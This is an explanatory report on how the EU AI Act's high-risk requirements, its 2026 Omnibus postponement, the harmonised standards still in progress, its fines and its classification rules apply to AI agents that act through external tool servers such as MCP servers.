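# The EU AI Act's rules on data governance, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity for high-risk AI systems, and how they apply to agents that act through external tool servers

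## What the AI Act regulates, and how an agent uses a tool server

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies across sectors, with exemptions including military use and scientific research. Its most detailed rules concern high-risk AI systems, such as software that filters job applications or rates a person's creditworthiness. Those rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI (Omnibus for short), amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

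The Act does not mention AI agents, which are AI systems that plan a series of steps and carry them out by calling other software. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that businesses already use agents in customer service, recruitment and clinical decision support. A tool server is a program, often run by another company, that offers agents functions such as reading a record or sending a message.

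### A product-safety law

In *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, the legal scholar Smuha (2025) calls the Act "a product safety legislation at heart". As with toys, cars and medical devices, legislators set requirements, the manufacturer shows before sale that the product meets them, and public authorities police the market afterwards. According to Smuha, the EU extended this method to AI because existing law did not sufficiently cover some of the harm AI can do to health, safety and fundamental rights, and because EU institutions feared that member states would respond with diverging national rules.

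The Act sets obligations according to risk, and the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring. The second covers high-risk systems, which must meet the requirements described below. The third covers chatbots, deepfakes and some other systems, which have transparency obligations. The fourth covers all other systems, which have no new obligations. A system counts as high-risk either because it is part of a regulated product (Annex I) or because its intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses (Annex III).

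Article 3 defines the terms on which the duties depend. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* gives the wording in force since July 2026. An AI system is a machine-based system, designed to operate with some degree of autonomy, that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions "that can influence physical or virtual environments". The term "general-purpose AI model" is narrower and covers models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. The large language models behind chatbots are the usual example. The high-risk rules apply to AI systems, while a separate chapter sets duties for general-purpose models, such as documenting the model for the companies that build on it.

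A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, for payment or free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission's questions and answers on the Act give the example of a developer that makes a CV-screening tool (provider) and a bank that uses it (deployer). A bank that builds such a tool for its own use holds both roles, because "putting into service" includes supply for own use. The Act also covers providers outside the EU that supply the EU market, and providers and deployers outside the EU whose system produces output used in the EU.

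The provider has most of the obligations and must meet most of them before release. It must put the system through a conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the requirements. Among the uses listed in Annex III, independent bodies currently have a remit to assess only biometric systems, and providers assess the others themselves. The provider then draws up a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. A substantial modification, meaning a later change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose, requires a new assessment.

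The requirements specify results but not the methods for achieving them. Harmonised standards, which are European technical standards, supply those methods. Once a standard is cited in the Official Journal of the EU, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming the system complies. The standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow them must document how it meets the requirements. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible, missed their August 2025 deadline, and the delay was a main reason for moving the application dates.

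Deployers do not repeat the assessment, but Article 26 requires them to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system's operation and keep the logs that are under their control. If they control the input data, they must also ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

### The seven requirements

The requirements are in Articles 9 to 15. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), reproduces these articles with the July changes.

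- Article 9, risk management: the provider must identify, evaluate and reduce the system's risks throughout its life.
- Article 10, data governance: the data sets used to train, validate and test the system must meet quality criteria, including relevance and sufficient representativeness.
- Article 11, technical documentation: the provider must draw up, before release, documents that demonstrate compliance, and keep them up to date.
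- Article 12, logging: the system must technically allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime.
- Article 13, transparency: deployers must receive instructions for use and be able to interpret the system's output.
- Article 14, human oversight: the design must let people oversee the system effectively while it is in use.
- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: the system must reach an appropriate level of all three and withstand outsiders' attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance.

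Of these duties, an external tool server most complicates data governance, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. The server supplies data that no one had at training time, and part of the record of what happened is stored on another company's machines. An action may be complete before anyone has looked at it, and an attacker can reach the agent through the server's reply.

None of the seven articles sets a numerical threshold. Article 8 ties compliance to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so measures that are enough for one system may not be enough for another, or for the same kind of system a few years later.

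### Agents under the existing definitions

The AI Act does not treat agents as a separate legal category, according to *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer from the European Commission's help desk for the Act. The Commission writes that an agent will typically contain at least a general-purpose AI model, and will count as an AI system because it usually has some form of interface. The definitions in Article 3(1) and Article 3(63) are therefore "sufficient to cover AI agents", and the rules for systems and models apply to them. If the agent is a high-risk system, those rules include the requirements above. Autonomy and tool use can also be a factor in designating the underlying model as one with systemic risk, which brings extra duties for the model's provider.

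A help-desk answer does not bind a court, but the text of the Act supports this one. Nannini and colleagues apply each element of the definition of an AI system to agents. "Varying levels of autonomy" covers both an agent that asks before every step and one that never asks, and "adaptiveness" covers an agent that adjusts to feedback. An agent influences "virtual environments" when it edits a database or sends an email. They think legislators deliberately left out the word "agent" so that the definition would survive changes in technology.

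Agents fall within the Act's definition of an AI system, but the Act does not fit them easily. Nannini and colleagues summarise earlier legal scholarship as finding that the Act assumes discrete products, static risks and fixed roles, and that these assumptions are harder to maintain when a system adapts, delegates and acts across a chain of tools. The Commission calls its regulatory considerations on agents "only preliminary at this stage". Its AI Office is monitoring developments and has put out a call for tenders that includes work on evaluating the safety and security of agents. The fact that the definition covers agents also does not settle whether a tool server run by another company is part of the AI system or part of its surroundings.

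### How a tool call works

A language model by itself produces text and cannot open a database or cancel a booking. An agent is a model wrapped in a program that treats some of the model's outputs as requests to run software, passes those requests on, and returns the results to the model. A tool call is one request to a tool server together with the server's reply.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used open standard for this exchange. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers now download the MCP software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times as often as at the start of the year. The protocol's previous version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) defines the host as the AI application, the client as a connector inside the host, and the server as the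 outside service that the client communicates with.

The exchange starts with discovery, in which the client requests a list of the server's tools and the server returns it. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), gives the example of a weather service with one tool, `get_weather`. The tool is listed with a one-line description in ordinary English and a schema, which defines in machine-readable form the inputs the tool accepts, in this case only a location. The host places the list in the model's context, the text the model processes before producing its next output.

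Suppose a user asks about the weather in New York. The model selects `get_weather` and fills in "New York" as the location. No programmer wrote a rule linking that question to that tool. In MCP, tools are called "model-controlled" because the model chooses them based on its understanding of the context and the user's request.

The client then sends the call to the server. The server checks the input, runs the tool and returns the result, that it is 72°F and partly cloudy. The client adds this result to the model's context, and the model uses the updated context to produce its next output, which may be an answer to the user or another call, perhaps to a different server.

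A tool that rejects an application or changes a customer's file uses the same kind of message as the weather tool. The model chooses the action, but the server carries it out, and the agent's side has only the request it sent and the reply it received.

A server may respond that it needs more information, and the client must then resend the request with the missing details. The server may also return an error, for instance if a departure date is in the past. The specification recommends passing such errors to the model so that it can correct the input and retry, so several failed attempts may precede one completed action. A server's list of tools can also change. Servers should notify clients of changes, but only clients that have subscribed. Either way, an agent may later encounter tools that its provider never tested.

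### What MCP fixes and what it leaves to the implementer

MCP standardises the messages that a client sends to list and call tools, and those that a server sends to describe each tool, return results and report errors. The specification also separates what implementers "must" do from what they "should" do. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation that implementers may depart from with good reason.

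Most of the binding duties fall on servers, which must validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs. On the client's side, where the agent runs, most safeguards are recommendations. Clients should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the inputs before sending them, check results before the model receives them, and log tool use for audit. However, clients must treat a server's notes on how its tools behave as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

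Under the MCP specification, there "should" always be a person in the loop who can deny a tool call, but the protocol "does not mandate any specific user interaction model". An agent that never asks for approval can therefore still conform to MCP. A call carries the tool's name, its inputs and some data about the protocol version and the client software. None of these standard fields records whether a person approved the call, so the server cannot easily tell.

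The July 2026 version also removed sessions (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Client and server used to open a connection with a handshake and could treat later messages as part of one conversation. Now each request stands alone and carries its own protocol version and list of client capabilities. If a server needs to link calls, for example to keep a shopping basket, it issues an identifier that the model must repeat in later calls. Removing sessions makes servers easier to run at scale, but MCP itself does not link the calls that belong to one task, so anyone reconstructing the task afterwards needs records from elsewhere. Names may not identify a tool either, because two servers can each offer a tool called `search`, and the protocol does not guarantee that the servers' own names differ.

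Conformity with MCP is evidence of little more than that two programs can communicate, so an agent can follow the protocol fully and still lack the approval step or the log that the Act may require.

### Four parties, possibly four companies

Suppose a bank uses an agent to help decide on loans. It bought the agent from a software firm, which built it on another company's language model. The agent fetches debt records from a server that a credit bureau runs.

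| Party | In the example | Position under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Developer of the language model | Provider of a general-purpose AI model, with duties under a separate chapter |
| Agent provider | Software firm | Provider of the AI system; must meet Articles 9 to 15 if it is high-risk |
| Deployer | Bank | Duties in use under Article 26 |
| Tool-server operator | Credit bureau | No role of its own; may count as a third-party supplier |

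The last row differs from the others because running a server that someone else's agent calls does not by itself make a company an "operator" under the Act. The Act defines operators as providers, deployers, product manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives. However, Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of tools or services used in it, with an exception for some free and open-source offerings.

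One company may also hold several roles. A bank that develops its own agent is both provider and deployer, and a model maker that sells a finished agent is the provider of both the model and the system. This combination of roles can change which authority supervises the system. Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office has exclusive competence over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model or belongs to the same group of companies as the model's developer. There are exceptions, such as for areas with specific sectoral supervision. The software firm in the example would ordinarily answer to a national authority because it built on another company's model.

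## The date of 2 August 2026 and its postponement

Under Article 113 of the AI Act as amended, the four duties apply from 2 December 2027, rather than 2 August 2026, to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III. They apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a product covered by Annex I. The bank's loan agent has the earlier date because rating a person's creditworthiness is an Annex III use. An agent that is a safety component in a medical device would normally have the later date.

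The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III, so the rules that classify systems as high-risk, the other requirements in Articles 9 to 15, and the obligations of providers and deployers start on the same two dates as the four duties. Until then, no authority can fine a company under the Act for lacking logs or human oversight, although a contract or another law may require something similar.

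The Omnibus also took machinery off the list of Annex I products to which the Act's requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other Annex I products, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, and it can limit the overlapping duties in Articles 9 to 15 to that extent. A provider of an agent for medical devices therefore can't yet know exactly what its duties will be.

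### How the date changed, and why

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the proposal linked the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of support tools, including harmonised standards. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council of the EU reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council approved the text on 29 June. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original date of 2 August. The legislators had shortened the usual twenty-day wait after publication to three days because the Omnibus would otherwise have entered into force after that date.

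The adopted law sets fixed dates, which companies can plan around, but the duties will now begin whether or not the standards are ready.

In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open the Omnibus, the European Union gives two main reasons for the delay. The standards were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. The legislators concluded that keeping the original date would have significantly raised compliance costs and put the effective application of the rules at risk.

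To help with the second problem, the Omnibus added Annex XIV, a list of codes that assessment bodies must use to state which kinds of AI system they are applying to assess. One code covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". The amended Act uses the word "agentic" only as a label for an assessor's field of competence, and does not define it or attach any duty to it.

There are reasonable arguments against the delay. Providers are allowed to comply without harmonised standards, so the lack of them made compliance harder but not impossible. The delay also disadvantages the people these systems assess. If a high-risk system helps a lender reject someone's loan application in early 2027, the applicant cannot rely on the Act's rules on human oversight or data quality.

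The recitals contain a partial reply. Without standards and guidance, national authorities might interpret the same broad requirements differently, and a company could spend heavily on a method that an authority later rejected. EU data protection law and the Act's own prohibitions also continue to provide some protection in the meantime. The argument about standards was strong on 2 August 2026, when the Commission had not yet cited any harmonised standard for the Act. But it doesn't help the rejected applicant, and data protection law lacks the Act's detailed design requirements for high-risk systems.

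### What did begin on 2 August 2026

The transparency duties in Article 50 started on the original date. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that chatbots and other interactive systems must tell people that they are dealing with AI, deepfakes need a label, and AI-generated content must carry marks that software can detect. More than 180 organisations have signed a code of practice on how to meet these duties for generated content. Providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks.

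These duties apply whether or not a system is classified as high-risk. An agent that writes to loan applicants generally already has to identify itself as AI, more than a year before its provider has to equip it with the log that Article 12 requires.

Enforcement also began for the prohibited practices and the rules on general-purpose AI models. The AI Office can now act against a model maker that fails to document its model. EUbusiness lists a dedicated channel for companies that build on a model to report its maker to the AI Office. The software firm in the loan example can use this channel today if it lacks the information it needs about the underlying model.

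Providers can also begin some of their preparation under the amended Act, because new Article 4a gives them a legal basis for processing sensitive personal data when they check high-risk systems for bias. Member states must also open regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test systems under an authority's supervision before release, by 2 August 2027. The Annex III rules start four months after that deadline, so a firm that waits for a new sandbox will have little time to act on what it learns there.

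### Systems released before the cut-off

Even after the new dates, Article 111(2) exempts a high-risk system from the rules if its provider placed it on the market or put it into service before the relevant date, unless the system's design changes significantly from that date on. The exemption covers deployers too, so a bank that uses an exempt agent has no duties under Article 26 for that agent. The Article 5 prohibitions still apply to exempt systems.

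The exemption applies to a system's type and model rather than to each unit. Under recital 39 of the Omnibus, if one unit was lawfully on the market or in service before the cut-off, the provider can keep selling units of the same type and model without additional certification, as long as the design stays the same.

For Annex III uses, the postponement therefore gives providers sixteen more months both to comply and to release systems that may never have to comply. The recital describes the exemption as a grace period that gives providers sufficient time. Needing time to comply is a good reason for a temporary exemption, but a weak reason for one that has no end date in the private sector.

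Suppose the software firm releases its loan agent in March 2027 and a first bank starts using it that summer. The agent is exempt when the rules begin on 2 December 2027. A second bank that buys the same version in February 2028 also gets an exempt system. In May 2028 the firm issues an update, and the outcome depends on what it changes:

- A security patch that leaves the agent's functions as they were should not end the exemption.
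- An update that lets the agent reject applications itself, when the earlier version only drafted recommendations for a loan officer, very probably does end it. The firm then has to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems, including the conformity assessment.
- A switch to a newer language model is harder to classify. The agent's purpose and tools may be the same, but its error rates may differ, and so may its treatment of particular groups of applicants.
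- The credit bureau may change its own server while the firm changes nothing. Whether that counts depends on whether the server is part of the AI system, which the Act leaves unclear.

Article 3 does not define "significant change". Under Recital 177 of the original Act, the term is equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", but this is hard to apply to exempt systems because they have never had a conformity assessment to compare the change with. A firm that wants to rely on the exemption would be wise to keep a detailed record of its system's design on 2 December 2027, including the model version and the list of tools, because it may have to show what has changed since.

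The timing of the update also matters. If the firm had updated the agent in November 2027 to let it reject applications, the new version would have been on the market before the cut-off and would be exempt. The cut-off for an agent in a medical device is 2 August 2028, so even a version updated in May 2028 would be exempt.

Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. An agent that helps a city decide on welfare benefits could therefore be exempt for up to two years and eight months after the rules start to apply, while the same provider's unchanged product for private banks could stay exempt indefinitely. In practice, many agents may not stay exempt for long, because their providers would have to forgo significant design improvements to keep the exemption.

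### The status of the standards

The European Commission requested standards in ten areas, including data governance, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, is responsible for drafting them. The Commission says the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the authorities.

The first standard to be completed was EN 18286, on quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks technology regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) connects it especially to Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. A provider that follows EN 18286 has a framework for organising its compliance work, but no presumption that its data, logs, oversight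 measures or security are adequate.

Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the drafts for those four subjects as all under development in July 2026. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard. During the enquiry stage, national standards bodies and other interested parties review and comment on a draft.

| Duty | Draft standard | Latest stage |
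|---|---|---|
| Data governance (Article 10) | prEN 18284, quality and governance of datasets | Under development in July 2026 |
| Logging (Article 12) | prEN 18229-1, logging | Enquiry from 28 May to 27 July 2026; publication listed for 30 May 2027 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | prEN 18229-3, human oversight | German enquiry open until 7 October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282, cybersecurity specifications | Enquiry from 7 May to 6 July 2026; publication listed for 12 January 2027 |

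The enquiry dates for the logging and cybersecurity drafts come from the Serbian standards institute's catalogue entries, ISS's *naSRPS EN 18229-1:2026* (2026) and *naSRPS EN 18282:2026* (2026). The expected publication dates are those listed for CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) and *prEN 18282* (2026). On 7 August, the German standards body DIN (2026) published the oversight draft for comment. The data governance draft covers training, validation and test data, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)*.

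Logging will also have an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that this standard had reached the final-draft stage, but that neither it nor the European draft was finished. An international standard does not automatically fit the Act. For example, the European Commission asked for a new quality-management standard because the goals and definitions of the existing international one, ISO/IEC 42001, did not match the Act's.

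To save time, CEN and CENELEC have adopted an exceptional measure under which a draft standard with a positive enquiry result can skip the usual formal vote, as described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). JTC 21 then deals with the enquiry comments in the next version, so the first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. Providers who build to it should expect a revision.

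On 27 November 2026, Teresa Anjinho, the EU Ombudswoman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions, asked the Commission for more transparency in how these standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The standards may not arrive in time. The Commission cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal about three months after its adoption. If the logging standard appears on 30 May 2027 and its citation takes as long, the citation will come around the end of August, roughly three months before the Annex III date of 2 December 2027. That would leave little time to redesign a product's logs. The schedule could also slip. The enquiry on the cybersecurity draft was due to start in August 2025 but started in May 2026, and a similar delay would push the logging standard past the Annex III date.

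The Omnibus has no mechanism for postponing the duties again in that case. Providers would have to show compliance by their own methods, with whatever help the Commission's guidelines offer. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue these guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26. For a provider planning a release in late 2027, the drafts are the best available guide to what the standards will require, but following a draft gives no presumption of conformity.

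### Fines and the authorities that impose them

Once the duties apply, a breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover in the preceding year, whichever is higher. Article 99(4), which sets this limit, covers Articles 10, 12, 14 and 15 indirectly, by penalising breaches of Article 16, under which providers must ensure that their systems meet those requirements. It also penalises breaches of the deployer's duties in Article 26. For supplying incorrect or misleading information to an authority, the maximum is lower, at €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

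For small and medium-sized enterprises, the limit is whichever of the two amounts is lower. The Omnibus extended this rule to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the definition of a medium-sized enterprise. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million therefore faces a fine of at most €3 million for breaching the logging rules, while a company with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million. Member states write the detailed rules on penalties, which may include warnings and other non-monetary measures.

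The Omnibus also added a penalty for breaches of Article 25(4), the rule on written agreements with suppliers, which now fall under the €15 million limit. The new wording refers to the obligations of "providers and operators", and a company that only runs a tool server is neither. The provider can therefore clearly be fined for a breach, but the server's owner might not be.

National market surveillance authorities enforce the high-risk rules in most cases, and the European Data Protection Supervisor enforces them for systems that EU institutions use. The AI Office has exclusive competence over AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, with exceptions that include Annex I products, critical infrastructure and certain systems that financial institutions provide. The AI Office is also responsible for AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

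In cases within its competence, the AI Office can inspect premises and order a company to give access to its AI system and to retain any data and documents needed to assess compliance. It can fine a company for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, including those not listed in Article 99(4). If a company refuses to comply with an order, the AI Office can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or worldwide annual turnover for each day of delay.

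The AI Office's exclusive competence extends to a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group. Suppose a model maker sells its own recruitment agent to a retailer and, after a complaint, nobody can reconstruct why the agent rejected an applicant. If the agent was never able to record the relevant events, the AI Office handles the case, because the model maker is the provider. If the agent did record them but the retailer deleted the logs too early, a national authority handles it. Either authority may need evidence from the company the other supervises to find out which happened, and the Omnibus requires them to cooperate.

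## When an agent's action falls under the high-risk rules

The AI Act classifies AI systems by their intended purpose, so no tool call is high-risk in itself. Its list of high-risk uses includes ranking job applicants, even though an agent can do that without moving money or deleting anything. The list does not include paying a company's invoices or tidying a shared drive, where an agent could send a large sum to the wrong account or delete years of work.

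The legal test is what the system is for, so the same call can be part of a high-risk use when one system makes it and not when another does. Suppose an agent reads a person's payment history from a credit bureau's server. If a bank uses the agent to judge whether that person can repay a loan, the call is part of a high-risk use. If the agent is the person's own budgeting assistant and only shows them what they still owe, it isn't. The server may receive an identical message in both cases. "High-risk action" is shorthand for an act that an agent performs as part of a high-risk use.

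Once a system is high-risk, even tool calls that look trivial matter. A loan agent that looks up an applicant's address may only be filling in a form, or it may be using the neighbourhood to assess credit risk.

### The two routes in Article 6

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and if those laws require a third-party conformity assessment. The European Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery.

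The Omnibus narrowed the term "safety component". Under its recital 7, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems that solely assist users, improve performance or add convenience do not have one, and being built into a regulated product is not enough. In a hospital, an agent that stops an infusion pump when the dose becomes dangerous would have a safety function, while an agent that answers nurses' questions about the pump's menus would not. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, this change, which includes a new Article 6(1a), starts on 2 August 2028, the same day as the rules for Annex I products.

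Article 6(2) covers uses, and most office agents that become high-risk will do so by this route. Annex III lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system does not become high-risk just by operating in one of these areas, because each area has its own closed list of uses. Three of them are especially relevant to agents that act through tool servers:

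- Point 2, critical infrastructure, covers systems "intended to be used as safety components" in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
- Point 4, employment, has two parts. Part (a) covers the "recruitment or selection of natural persons", which includes placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. Part (b) covers decisions that affect the terms of "work-related relationships", promotion or termination. It also covers allocating tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics", and monitoring and evaluating people's performance and behaviour at work.
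- Point 5, essential services, has four parts. Part (a) covers systems that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Part (b) covers systems that "evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score", except for detecting financial fraud. Part (c) covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. Part (d) covers classifying emergency calls, dispatching or prioritising emergency services, and triage of emergency patients.

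### How the Commission reads "intended purpose"

The most detailed official guide to these provisions is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. It is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission extended the consultation by a month, to 23 July, and plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. As of early December, the May draft still appears to be the latest version. It predates the final text of the Omnibus by about two months, so its reasoning and examples may change.

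Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. The European Commission proposes a stricter rule for products with many uses. If the provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose will include those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given the system's capabilities. A firm that sells an agent for "any office task" may therefore be providing a high-risk system even if it never mentioned recruitment.

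A provider that wants to exclude high-risk uses of its agent must set clear, concrete limits and keep them consistent across all its material. The Commission considers "merely asserting" an exclusion insufficient if the provider's examples or product positioning promote the excluded use. For example, forbidding CV screening in the terms of service is not enough if a video on the provider's website shows the agent picking the best applicants.

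The draft treats a foreseeable use as an intended one unless the provider has ruled it out, which stretches the definition somewhat. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies, and the Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside that purpose. There is a good reason for the draft's interpretation, since otherwise providers could best protect themselves by describing their products vaguely. But a provider could challenge it in court, and it's hard to say how the court would decide.

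Adding a person to the process does not change a system's classification either. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot alter the system's purpose or area of use, and that Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. An agent that asks a recruiter to approve every rejection is therefore high-risk, as is one that sends the rejections itself. The person's role can still help show that the system's own task is narrow enough for an exemption in Article 6(3).

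### Close calls in employment and finance

Many of the draft's examples pair two similar systems, one high-risk and the other not. In employment, the European Commission defines "decision" broadly, as any act or omission of the employer that materially affects a worker's position. This includes cases where a manager formally decides but relies significantly on the system's output. Refusing a request for leave counts as a decision, but moving a lunch break within an assigned shift does not.

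Whether an agent that allocates tasks falls under point 4(b) depends on the criteria it uses. An agent that withholds delivery slots from couriers who often decline jobs is covered because it allocates work by behaviour, while one that assigns each delivery to the nearest courier generally is not. The draft also treats permanently suspending a platform worker's account as equivalent to dismissal.

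In finance, point 5(b) covers consumer loans and mortgages but not premium credit cards or travel loans, which the Commission does not regard as essential services. Point 5(b) also excludes agents that assess only companies. Point 5(c) covers life and health insurance but not car or home insurance.

The fraud exception in point 5(b) is wide. It covers a system whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud, even if a lender later uses its output in a credit assessment. Wrongly flagging an applicant as a suspected fraudster can harm them as much as giving them a low credit score, but only an agent that does the scoring is high-risk under this point. Point 5(c) has no exception for fraud detection.

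### The exemptions in Article 6(3)

A system with a use listed in Annex III is not classed as high-risk if it meets at least one of four conditions. The explanations below follow the European Commission's draft.

- **Narrow procedural task.** Sorting school applications by the grade applied for, finding duplicates and flagging incomplete forms all qualify. Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" does not, because that involves a judgement about their value to the decision.
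- **Improving a finished human activity.** The system may make a written decision clearer or point out contradictions in it. It may not produce a substantially different result.
- **Detecting decision-making patterns.** The system may compare a completed assessment with earlier ones and report the differences, as when it finds anomalies in a teacher's grading. It must not replace or influence the assessment without proper human review.
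- **Preparatory task.** Indexing and searching files before an assessment qualifies, and so does supplying an official with the relevant legal provisions. A recommendation on the individual case goes too far.

These exemptions are not available to systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1). They also don't depend on a separate test of how dangerous the system is. A system that meets a condition is exempt even if some risk remains, and a provider cannot exempt a ranking tool by proving that it ranks accurately. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the conditions in light of whether the system materially influences the outcome of a decision, and to interpret them narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

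A system that profiles people cannot use any of the four exemptions. The Act uses the definition in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their work performance, economic situation, health or reliability. Simply grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. In one of the draft's examples, a tool looks for deviations from a company's past hiring decisions, which could qualify for the exemption for detecting patterns. But the tool also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it is high-risk. Agents in recruitment and lending can rarely use the exemptions, since their purpose is usually to evaluate people from their data.

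A provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies. Before release, it must document the system's intended purpose, why the use falls under Annex III, which condition the system meets and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. It must give this assessment to an authority on request. It must also register the system in a public EU database. The EU kept this duty in the Omnibus but reduced the information required. If the system is exempt, neither the provider nor its customers have the high-risk duties for it.

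Under Article 80, authorities can re-examine how a provider classified its system and require the provider to bring the system into compliance. They can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to get around the rules. The Commission encourages deployers to look up an exempted system in the database before buying it.

Agents that work together are less likely to qualify for the exemption. If several AI systems form a larger one, and their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, the European Commission treats the combination as a single system, and a part that would be exempt by itself loses its exemption. The draft explicitly applies this to agents that coordinate through linked actions, provided that the actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The law firm Freshfields reads the remaining exemption as covering only genuinely separable components that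 do procedural or preparatory work and do not contribute to that purpose.

Another, broader paragraph of the draft denies the exemption to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating the condition about a shared high-risk purpose. Taken literally, it would make an interview scheduler high-risk as soon as it worked with any other agent. The Commission probably did not mean this, since it accepts elsewhere that separable parts can stay exempt, but it should correct the wording in the final version.

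### Four cases

A recruiter uploads 200 CVs to a general office assistant that can read files, search the web and send email, and asks it for the ten best candidates. Choosing them means evaluating candidates under point 4(a), and it involves profiling, so no exemption is available. Under the draft, the assistant was a high-risk system from the start if its provider advertised it for all kinds of office work and never ruled out recruitment. In that case, the provider should have met all the requirements before release, but may not have to apply them to everything the assistant does. For credit-scoring systems with several purposes, the European Commission limits the compliance assessment to the high-risk purpose, and the same reasoning presumably applies here.

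If the provider excluded recruitment clearly and in all its material, the recruiter has used the assistant outside its intended purpose. The employer may then take on the provider's obligations for having changed that purpose, but it is unclear whether a single request from a recruiter changes a system's purpose or merely misuses the system. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which governs such changes. Classification also depends on who is using the assistant. If an applicant asks it to tailor a CV to the vacancy, the draft puts that use outside point 4(a) because the applicant, not the employer, controls it.

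One example in the European Commission's draft is an agent that only schedules interviews. It compares recruiters' calendars with candidates' availability, proposes times, sends reminders and arranges sign-language interpretation for those who need it. The Commission places the agent within recruitment but exempts it as a narrow procedural task because its work is purely logistical. The provider must still document the assessment and register the system.

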